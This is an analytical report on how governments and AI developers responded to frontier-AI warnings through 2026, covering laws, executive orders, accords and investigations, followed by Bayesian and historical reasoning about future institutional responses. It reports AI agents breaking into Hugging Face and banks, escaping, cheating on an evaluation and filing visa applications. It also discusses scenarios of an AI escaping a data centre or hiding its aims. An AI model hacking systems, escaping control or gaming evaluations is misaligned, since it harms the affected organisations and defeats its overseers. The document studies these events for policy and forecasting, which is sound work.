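In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest models, while smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

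Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. His administration thought such rules held back American companies. In July it published an AI Action Plan for keeping the US ahead, along with orders to speed up data centre construction and promote exports of American AI, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). A president can impose duties by executive order much faster than Congress can pass a law, but the next president can revoke the order just as quickly.

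In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime instead of bias. In June the US renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that earlier officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. Both institutes still test models for severe risks, so the new names suggest a change in political priorities more than an end to safety work.

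The EU has postponed only some of its AI rules. In July 2026 it delayed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire, from August 2026 to December 2027, and its rules for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not comply sensibly before the technical standards were ready. The EU did not postpone its separate rules for general-purpose models, the rules that matter most for frontier AI companies.

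### The laws that advanced

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed another frontier AI bill, SB 53, exactly one year later. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. New York adopted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. SB 53 does not require outside audits, but Illinois passed a law on them in July 2026.

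The EU has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

#### The fight over state laws

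State laws matter a great deal in the US because Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. The technology industry and the Trump administration have tried to override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some federal broadband money.

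The administration also opposed at least one state bill directly. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports. The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, was a Republican, and a state House committee had approved it without dissent. It died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

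Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argues that businesses need one national standard because states may define AI products differently and impose conflicting duties, which would be especially expensive for small companies. Fiefia wants Congress to deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposed a draft that would have frozen state laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

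Both arguments have merit, and a federal law at least as strict as the best state laws could largely satisfy both. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026. The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed letting more protective state laws stand, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

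### Mythos and the order of June 2026

A company's warning about its own model changed the Trump administration's approach in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that it would limit access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) identifies Anthropic's announcement as a main cause of the alarm in Washington.

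Trump's executive order asks companies to let the government review their models 30 days before release. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, but the White House abandoned it in May after an internal dispute, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The final text rules out using the review to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order (Fortune, 2026), which placed little burden on them because they could decline to take part.

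The US government did use binding powers that summer, but under export law. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and describes the administration as restricting and releasing models with few rules and little transparency. The administration lifted the controls around the start of July. The episode is good evidence that the government can stop a frontier model quickly, but weaker evidence that it has a safety policy, because companies could not easily tell how to avoid another suspension.

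### What changed after the Hugging Face attack?

The second half of 2026 is the closest thing so far to a test of how governments respond to a warning shot. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and other incidents soon became public. People disagreed about what these events meant, as Yudkowsky's fire-alarm argument would lead us to expect. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, said the logs showed that the systems were following instructions rather than acting on their own.

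#### Calls to slow down

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of creating their successors. These tools would let companies and governments check that a slowdown was happening and that everyone was following the same rules. Unlike the signatories of the 2023 letter, the employees did not call for an immediate pause.

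OpenAI endorsed the letter. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said that AI development might "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. That wording left OpenAI free to continue as before. Still, the letter weakened an old objection to such warnings, that they came from outsiders who did not understand the technology.

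In his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei called for independent evaluators inside companies, industry coordination on how fast to advance, and international cooperation between governments. Anthropic could provide only the evaluators on its own. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of both companies separately repeated their calls for tighter rules and pointed to their companies' recent pauses.

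#### The White House accord and the task force

Trump's main response was a voluntary accord on controls inside AI companies. He signed it on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Trump called the companies' promises "morally binding", as MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported, but no court can enforce them.

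The accord later gained some deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. These dates make the accord easier to check than most of the 2023 commitments. But each company hires its own auditor, and the government has announced no penalty for missing a deadline.

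On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump's administration now calls AI "super intelligence". The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to recommend what the government should do. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force's first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

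The task force had already told AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic prompted this directive. Its agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports.

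The directive's legal force is doubtful. A few days after the task force issued it, Clayton said he was still considering whether to make reporting mandatory. He was clearer that a company is responsible for the damage if its product hacks a website. This is the opposite of Sunak's position in 2023, because a government can hold companies responsible for damage without understanding how their models work.

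#### Investigations and lawsuits

The FTC can compel companies to cooperate. It confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating the industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for information, each more than 50 pages long, and on 26 October it ordered Anthropic executives to testify. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that Reuters described the inquiry as the first official US law-enforcement action over rogue AI agents.

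By early November the FTC had not accused anyone of breaking the law, but Anthropic warned potential investors that the investigation could bring large costs and force it to change the design of its models. The FTC could also do some harm by investigating METR, since outside evaluators may become less willing to examine an incident if doing so exposes them to an inquiry.

States moved towards penalties faster than the federal government. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, claiming that it had built a dangerous product without adequate safeguards or oversight. Two days later Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other companies over apparent intrusions into banks by AI agents. The investigation may not lead to charges, according to the Bulgarian newspaper *24 Chasa*, citing Reuters. Both officials relied on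 existing law, which allowed them to act within months. A court could order OpenAI to change its practices or pay damages, but lawsuits usually take years.

Other countries had fewer ways to act because the companies responsible are American. Australia held a hearing, which could put facts on record but could not by itself impose any duty on a company.

#### The US–China dialogue

The US and China agreed in late September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two sides wanted to avoid misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. He also warned against illusions about their differences (*Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Mint).

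Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, then met in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put this in a written statement. An unwritten agreement can still help, particularly if officials keep talking, but neither side can check whether the other is following it. The companies' staff had requested tools for this kind of checking.

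#### Trump's refusal to slow AI

Trump rejected a slowdown throughout these months. He said the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" or anything else that would "control or stifle" the technology, which he called "almost completely good". He accepted that it had some bad elements and that people had to be careful. Clayton gave the strategic reason that "the risk of not being first is high" (quoted in STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026)).

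Voters gave Congress a reason to disagree in November's elections. Democrats won both chambers, and 56% of voters in one exit poll said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Some of those voters may have cared more about electricity bills than about losing control of AI, since voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

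The new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds they would need in each to override a presidential veto. Any strong federal law before 2029 will therefore need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Some Republicans are interested, and members of both parties launched an AI safety caucus in the House in November.

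### Was restraint correct?

Governments may have been right to hold back. Nobody in 2023 knew what dangerous AI would look like, so an early law might have targeted the wrong things. The proposed six-month pause would have stopped work on systems slightly more powerful than GPT-4, which proved useful and caused no catastrophe. Even Trump's June 2026 order was out of date within weeks. It concerned models that companies were about to release, but one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was a prototype OpenAI never intended to release.

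This is a strong argument against detailed technical rules, but it applies less to rules on reporting, audits and emergency shutdown, which depend less on predicting exactly what will go wrong. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down promptly. After discovering its role in the July 2026 attack, OpenAI took nine days to stop every version of one of the models involved. A legal duty might not have prevented that delay, but it would have addressed the right problem. SB 53 also requires large developers to send California summaries of the risks they find in using models internally, so lawmakers had noticed that danger before the attack.

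Supporters of restraint also fear that a slowdown in the US alone would let China take the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that Chinese developers release many of their models for anyone to download, and that these models are catching up with American ones. Axios also reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI. A long pause could therefore hurt American savers while other countries kept developing AI.

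The argument about China is a serious objection to a long pause by one country. It is much weaker against incident reports or audits, which take up some staff time but don't stop a company from training models. The 2026 letter largely accepted the argument, since it called for an international system of verification before any slowdown. The main disagreement is about whether the US should start building that system now. Waiting makes sense if the danger is distant or China would never cooperate. But if verification takes years to develop, a government that waits for a clearer warning may not have the system when it needs it.

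It is also too early to draw a firm conclusion, because legislatures rarely pass major laws within five months of an event and the task force has not yet made its recommendations. As of December 2026, the US government has responded to the summer's incidents faster than it did to the warnings of 2023, but less forcefully than Biden did with his order.

The table pairs the main warnings with responses that followed them. In several cases, other events also contributed to the response.

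| Warning | Response | Delay | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | White House commitments, July 2023 | 4 months | No |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Biden's executive order, October 2023 | 5 months | It did, until January 2025 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Bletchley declaration and first institutes, November 2023 | 5 months | No |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Laws in California, New York and Illinois, September 2025 to July 2026 | 28 to 38 months | Yes, though New York's only from January 2027 |
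| Extinction statement, May 2023 | EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models, August 2026 | 38 months | Yes |
| Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Trump's executive order, June 2026 | 2 months | No, since companies can decline the review |
| Hugging Face attack, disclosed July 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 | 10 weeks | No |
| Hugging Face attack and other incidents | FTC investigation, confirmed September 2026 | 10 weeks | Companies must answer, but have no new safety duties |
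| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US–China dialogue, agreed September 2026 | 2 months | No |
| Visa applications by Anthropic's agents, May to August 2026 | Directive to report incidents, October 2026 | 2 to 5 months | Doubtful |
| Reports of attacks by OpenAI's agents, from July 2026 | California's lawsuit, November 2026 | About 4 months | Only if a court rules against OpenAI or it settles |

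## Can past failures predict how institutions will respond to more advanced AI?

So far, companies and governments have only had to respond to AI systems that people could still switch off and repair. Forecasters want to know how these institutions would handle more capable systems. The simplest method is to assume that institutions will behave as they did before, and Yudkowsky's Law of Continued Failure is a strong version of that assumption. We can use probability theory to work out how much one failure should change our expectations about the next.

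### How much does one ignored warning tell us?

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that half of institutions are sound and half are poor, and that a sound institution ignores a clear warning 20% of the time and a poor one 80% of the time. If 50 sound and 50 poor institutions each receive a warning, 10 of the sound ones and 40 of the poor ones will ignore it. An institution that ignores the warning therefore has a 40 in 50, or 80%, chance of being poor. This calculation uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

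The chance that the same institution ignores the next warning is 68% (80% × 80% + 20% × 20%), up from 50% before the first warning.

One failure makes another more likely, but not nearly as certain as Yudkowsky's law suggests. In this example, a second ignored warning raises the chance that the institution is poor to 94% and the chance that it ignores a third warning to 76%. The chance of another ignored warning can never pass 80%, because even a poor institution heeds one clear warning in five. Each heeded warning also cancels out one ignored warning.

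How much we can infer from an ignored warning depends heavily on how clear the warning was. Suppose it was so vague that a sound institution would ignore it 60% of the time and a poor one 80%. If an institution ignored it, the chance that the institution is poor rises from 50% to only 57%, and the chance that it will ignore another equally vague warning rises from 70% to 71%. Old warnings look clearer once people know what happened next, so people tend to infer too much from the fact that an institution ignored them.

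More seriously, the calculation assumes the institution stays the same. A warning, or the harm that follows it, may change the institution for better or worse.

| Effect of ignoring the first warning | Chance the institution is now poor | Chance it ignores the next warning |
|---|---|---|
| The institution does not change | 80% | 68% |
| Harm follows, and half of the poor institutions reform | 40% | 44% |
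| No harm follows, and half of the sound institutions become careless | 90% | 74% |

If half of the poor institutions reform, an institution that has failed is less likely to ignore the next warning than it was before it failed. The break-even point is 37.5%, above which a past failure is a reason to expect better behaviour. The last row is a simple version of Vaughan's normalisation of deviance, in which getting away with a breach makes the next one easier.

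OpenAI's record in 2026 suggests an institution that can reform more than one that never changes, because the company did not act on warnings in May and June and then stopped work in August and September. But if a badly run institution would also have stopped under the same public pressure, the pauses are weak evidence about which kind of institution OpenAI is.

A forecaster who uses the law therefore needs to know how often a warning or disaster leads an institution to reform. People usually look to history for the answer.

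### Did COVID-19 show that more time would not help?

In 2020 Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, used the COVID-19 pandemic to question whether a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the economy over several years instead of suddenly, would be safer. Many researchers expected it to be, because institutions could learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that the problem was serious.

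Krakovna argued that COVID-19 had offered all three advantages and that most institutions had wasted them. They had not applied the lessons of SARS, an earlier coronavirus. Many countries saw the danger in February but lost a month when they could have stocked up on tests and protective equipment. As late as March, some articles still dismissed the virus as no worse than flu. She concluded that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved, though she called the argument speculative. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* also says that a slow takeoff is not clearly safer in every way, but argues that it is more likely to end well overall.

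Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that most institutions had acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough if AI took years to become dangerous. He admitted that AI might never produce a single crisis that forced a quick decision. He also pointed out that alignment researchers want to prevent dangerous systems from existing, while governments in 2020 were trying to limit the damage from a virus already spreading. He thought the fairer comparison was with what governments had done to prevent pandemics before COVID-19.

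Shah had also argued that the pandemic created many new problems, such as worldwide shortages of masks, whereas the causes of misaligned AI would be familiar by the time they mattered most. He gave up part of this argument when another researcher objected that governments had also failed at old, well-understood tasks.

Matthew Barnett thought the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff, because the virus appeared suddenly while AI would do valuable work in public for years beforehand. Krakovna replied that familiarity could make people complacent. If everyone had a household robot, some people would take its good behaviour as proof that fears about AI were exaggerated.

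One commenter in the discussion calculated that the median European country had more than ten times as many deaths per head as the best performers, such as Taiwan. A country that controls its borders can protect its own people even when its neighbours do badly, but a careful AI company cannot protect itself or anyone else from a catastrophe caused by a careless rival. The worst response may therefore matter more for AI than the average one, which makes the comparison more worrying than Shah's two-month figure suggests.

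However, the debate took place before the vaccines arrived. Companies developed them in less than a year, with governments promising to buy them. Some institutions that had been slow to recognise the danger acted very quickly once they had a promising remedy and a reason to pay for it.

### Ozone, Y2K and leaded petrol

Protecting the ozone layer is the most encouraging comparison. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in fridges and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Producers disputed this for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which every country has since joined. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them a commercial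 reason to join.

The Montreal Protocol is evidence that governments can restrict a profitable technology worldwide before it causes mass deaths. A few large companies made most CFCs, much as a few companies train the most capable AI models. But the largest producer, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes, and CFCs were a small part of its business. A frontier AI company has no substitute to sell if governments ban its main product.

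Y2K is a good example of preparation. Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Some countries that did much less also had few problems, so people still argue about how much of the work was necessary. The fault had a known fix and a deadline that could not be moved, and nobody made money by leaving it in place. Dangerous AI differs in that it has no agreed date and companies make a great deal of money by continuing to develop AI.

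Yudkowsky and Soares chose less comfortable cases for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One is the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, which they use to show how hard it is to control a process that can speed itself up faster than people can react. The control rods briefly increased the reactor's power when operators inserted them. Engineers had noticed this at another plant in 1983, but Chernobyl's operators did not know how dangerous it could be. After the explosion, the Soviet authorities modified their other reactors of the same type and kept running them. The last reactor at Chernobyl did not close until 2000.

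The book also discusses leaded petrol, which may be the most useful warning about the pauses of 2026. Several workers who made the lead additive died of poisoning in 1924. The manufacturer suspended sales the next year while the US surgeon general investigated, and resumed them in 1926 after his committee found no good grounds for a ban. The United States did not completely ban leaded petrol for cars until 1996. The industry had made its factories safer, which dealt with the visible deaths, but the damage to children's brains was gradual and much harder to trace, and it continued for decades. AI companies could make a similar mistake if they repaired their test environments but released models whose aims they could not check.

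Yudkowsky and Soares find some hope in history as well as warnings. They point out that the nuclear powers have avoided a nuclear war, partly because their leaders knew that they would suffer too. A similar fear would restrain AI developers only if they believed that they would suffer in a disaster they caused.

| Case | What it suggests for AI | Was the harm visible? | Was there a known remedy? | Who profited from continuing? |
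|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Slow and very uneven responses | Yes, within weeks | Partly, until vaccines arrived | Few people, but restrictions were costly |
| Ozone layer | Worldwide limits are possible | Yes, to scientists | Yes, substitutes | CFC producers, modestly |
| Y2K | Institutions prepare well for a known deadline | Not before the date, except in tests | Yes | Nobody |
| Leaded petrol | A short pause, then decades of harm | Among workers, but not among the public | Yes, other additives and fuels | The car, oil and chemical industries |
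| Chernobyl | Repairs, but continued operation | Yes | Yes, for the design flaw | The state, which needed electricity |
| Avoiding nuclear war | Rivals hold back when they expect to suffer | Yes, after Hiroshima | Yes, not using the weapons | Nobody, in a full-scale war |

AI dangers differ from one another on each of these points, so a forecast that compares AI as a whole to ozone or to lead will miss important differences. A broken sandbox has visible effects and a known repair, so a company can deal with it much as engineers dealt with Y2K. A model that hides its aims would cause no visible harm at first, would have no proven remedy and might earn its developer billions. Leaded petrol is a closer match for this second danger, although the petrol industry had alternatives to lead.

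### Scoring predictions about institutions

It is easy to pick historical comparisons that support a prediction you have already made. Forecasts with dates are a harder test because the forecaster has to commit to an answer before the outcome is known.

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published a scenario of AI progress up to 2026. He correctly predicted that the United States would restrict exports of advanced chips to China, but the government acted sooner than he expected. His scenario placed the restrictions in mid-2024, and they came in late 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

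In the 2020 discussion of COVID-19, the computer engineer Wei Dai predicted that AI risk would become a political dispute and that dangerous AI would easily find human allies. The first prediction has held up. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February 2026 after the company refused some of the Pentagon's demands. Trump attacked Anthropic's staff as left-wing and ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. A judge later blocked the label. But members of both parties have supported bills on frontier AI, and the prediction is vague enough that almost any argument in Washington would fit it.

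#### Would catching an AI trying to escape make a company stop?

In August 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, asked whether developers would slow down or withdraw a model if they caught it trying to escape. He imagined a company whose AIs can do almost all intellectual work, where an engineer catches one of them hacking its way out of the data centre and stops it just in time.

Shlegeris thought a company might well keep using an AI that had tried to escape. The AI would be extremely valuable, and the company's leaders would worry about rivals with similar systems. Sceptics could dismiss the escape attempt as an accident or as the model playing a role. The company could train the AI until it stopped trying to escape, but this might only teach it to be more careful.

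Events two years later gave some support to both optimists and pessimists. OpenAI paused some of its most valuable training after its agents broke out, which is more than Shlegeris's argument might lead people to expect. But it restarted the training within weeks and kept selling its existing products. Anthropic also first explained its own incidents partly by saying that the models believed they were in a simulation, much as Shlegeris expected sceptics to argue.

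Neither case fully tests how institutions would respond to more advanced AI. METR found that OpenAI's agents were mainly trying to cheat on an evaluation, whereas Shlegeris imagined AIs that systematically worked against their developer. Those AIs were also far more valuable than today's, so the developer would lose much more by stopping them.

#### The institutions in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed public forecasts of how institutions might behave. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over most of its own research during 2027. In mid-2026 China begins to centralise its AI companies' research under state control. Late that year the Pentagon quietly gives OpenBrain more work. In early 2027 the company keeps its best model from the public, and the president takes technology leaders'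 advice to hold off on major action. By July, OpenBrain's rivals ask for rules to slow it down, but they are too late.

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has agreed to share models with the UK's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only public release as deployment, so British officials know nothing about its internal models. This part of the scenario already seems realistic, because an agreement worded that way would not have covered the unreleased prototype that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

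In February 2026, two of the scenario's authors graded its predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on measurable things, such as test scores and revenue, was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and judges most of the other predictions to be on pace. These results are very little evidence about institutions, because almost all the forecasts about governments were for 2026 or later. In the scenario, OpenBrain led its rivals by three to nine months, but the review found that the real leader was at most about two months ahead. A company with such a small lead has less time to pause for safety before a rival overtakes it.

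FutureSearch, whose forecasters had worked on the original timelines, compared the government forecasts with events and found "an unnerving number of parallels", including Pentagon contracts and Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations. Some of these matches are loose. In the story, the White House prepares to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to give rivals' data centres to OpenBrain, whereas the Pentagon actually threatened to use it to make Anthropic remove safeguards. OpenBrain also keeps its model secret, while Anthropic published a long description of what Mythos could do.

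*AI 2027 Tracker One Year of Predictions vs Reality* (2026), by a consultant in Hamburg, counts 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four as behind. It finds that predictions about safety, security and government have come true sooner than those about capabilities. But none of its six categories is for failed predictions. A prediction that never comes true can stay "behind" or "emerging" indefinitely, so the score makes the scenario look more accurate than it is.

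In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the United States to start some form of government AGI project, which he called "The Project", by 2027 or 2028. A commenter's tally in *How did Leo do* lists this forecast as still open. *Situational Awareness A Two Year Scorecard* (2026) grades eight of his main predictions as three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. It also lists the evidence that would change each verdict, which makes the grading easier to challenge.

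| Prediction | Made | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk becomes a political dispute (Dai) | 2020 | The US government tried to blacklist Anthropic, though some bills have support from both parties | Right, but vague |
| The US restricts chip exports to China in mid-2024 (Kokotajlo) | 2021 | It did so in late 2022 | Right policy, wrong date |
| A developer may carry on after catching its AI trying to escape (Shlegeris) | 2024 | OpenAI paused some work for weeks, then resumed | Disputed |
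| The US starts a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 (Aschenbrenner) | 2024 | No public project to build AGI | Open |
| China begins to centralise AI research in mid-2026 (*AI 2027*) | 2025 | No public evidence, but it could be secret | Probably wrong, disputed |
| The Pentagon quietly expands its work with the leading company in late 2026 (*AI 2027*) | 2025 | It signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, then fell out with it publicly | Disputed |
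| The leading company keeps its best model from the public in January 2027 (*AI 2027*) | 2025 | Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, but announced it openly | Early, disputed |
| The White House plans to use the Defense Production Act in August 2027 (*AI 2027*) | 2025 | The Pentagon threatened to use it by early 2026, for a different purpose | Early, disputed |
| Rivals ask for rules too late to slow the leader in July 2027 (*AI 2027*) | 2025 | Leading companies have already asked for common rules | Too early |

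When these forecasters got the timing wrong, governments usually acted earlier than expected. This counts against the idea that institutions always wait until it is too late. However, acting early does not necessarily improve safety, as the threat to make Anthropic remove its safeguards shows.

Expert surveys have been less useful for predicting how institutions will respond. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts which safety practices AGI companies should adopt, and 98% supported testing by outside auditors. The researchers did not ask how the experts expected companies or governments to respond to a warning.

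### Why the record is a weak guide

The cases are few, and they influenced one another. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work after three discoveries in 2026: the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's own break-ins and OpenAI's escape in September. Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI made its September decision while people were still angry about what happened in July. Even if the cases were independent, three stops out of three would be consistent with companies stopping anywhere from about 30% to 100% of the time (95% confidence interval).

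Selection effects can make a sound institution look like a poor one. Take the institution from the Bayesian example that ignores only 20% of warnings. Suppose the public hears about 90% of the warnings it ignores, because they tend to end badly, but only 10% of those it heeds. Out of 100 warnings, the public would learn about 18 that the institution ignored and eight that it heeded, so it would seem to ignore 69% of warnings. Companies can create the opposite distortion by announcing their pauses and keeping quiet about warnings they ignored without harm.

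A very detailed forecast is easier to test than a vague one, but it is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepts this trade-off and defends detail because it gives people specific hypotheses to examine. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones did, the whole story has only an 11% chance of coming true. Scoring each step separately is fairer, as long as the scorer decides beforehand what would count as a miss.

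A forecast can change the events it describes. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* reports that the US vice-president, JD Vance, said in an interview that he had read *AI 2027*. The warning might help the government prevent the events it predicts. But the response also argues that many readers took the scenario as a lesson about competing with China. If so, it could encourage the race its authors feared. Forecasters therefore need to consider how the government might react to the forecast itself.

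More capable AI may also leave institutions less time to respond. FutureSearch reports that by early 2026, the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time a person would need, was doubling every four months. The first binding state laws on frontier AI came 28 months after the extinction statement of May 2023. If the doubling rate held, AI systems could complete tasks 128 times as long after a delay of that length. The rate may not last, and longer tasks are not necessarily more dangerous, but a law written in response to one generation of AI could easily end up applying to a very different one.

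AI might also help institutions respond faster. Anthropic used Claude to search millions of transcripts for past incidents, and OpenAI used AI agents to find weaknesses in its own defences. Krakovna thought that AI tools might improve institutions during a slow takeoff, but was not confident that they would. Managers may still take weeks to agree on what to do about a problem that a tool can find in an afternoon.

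### What could a careful forecaster say now?

If another leading US company has a public incident in 2027 involving a fault that engineers know how to repair, the company will probably stop some of the work involved for days or weeks. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating a probability from a few cases, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so three stops out of three become four out of five, or 80%. But the three cases were linked and the companies were under unusual scrutiny, so "more likely than not" is safer than any exact figure. The forecast should be lower for an incident that the company could keep secret.

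If such an incident leads to a new US federal policy, a voluntary measure could arrive within two to five months, which was roughly the delay after the warnings of 2023 and the incidents of 2026. A binding law would probably take much longer, since most of the binding rules that followed the extinction statement came 28 to 38 months after it. Regulators and state attorneys general can act within a few months under existing law, as California did.

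These delays matter most if AI research speeds up sharply. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median estimate in February 2026 for the time from AI that fully automates coding to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. If either is right, a law that takes 28 months to pass would come too late unless lawmakers had started on it before AI fully automated coding. Rules already in force, and officials with existing power to stop a company, would matter far more than new laws.

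There is no good basis for estimating how likely institutions are to respond well to a danger with no known fix. In the 2020 debate, Shah said he would defend putting the chance of extinction in a slow takeoff below 80%, and probably below 50%. He reasoned that even if alignment proved impossible, people could coordinate not to build powerful AI. Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic. The pauses of 2026 can't settle their disagreement, because the companies expected to restart within weeks. A more relevant case would be a company that held back its best model for a year because it could not tell whether the model was hiding its aims, while a rival kept selling one just as capable.
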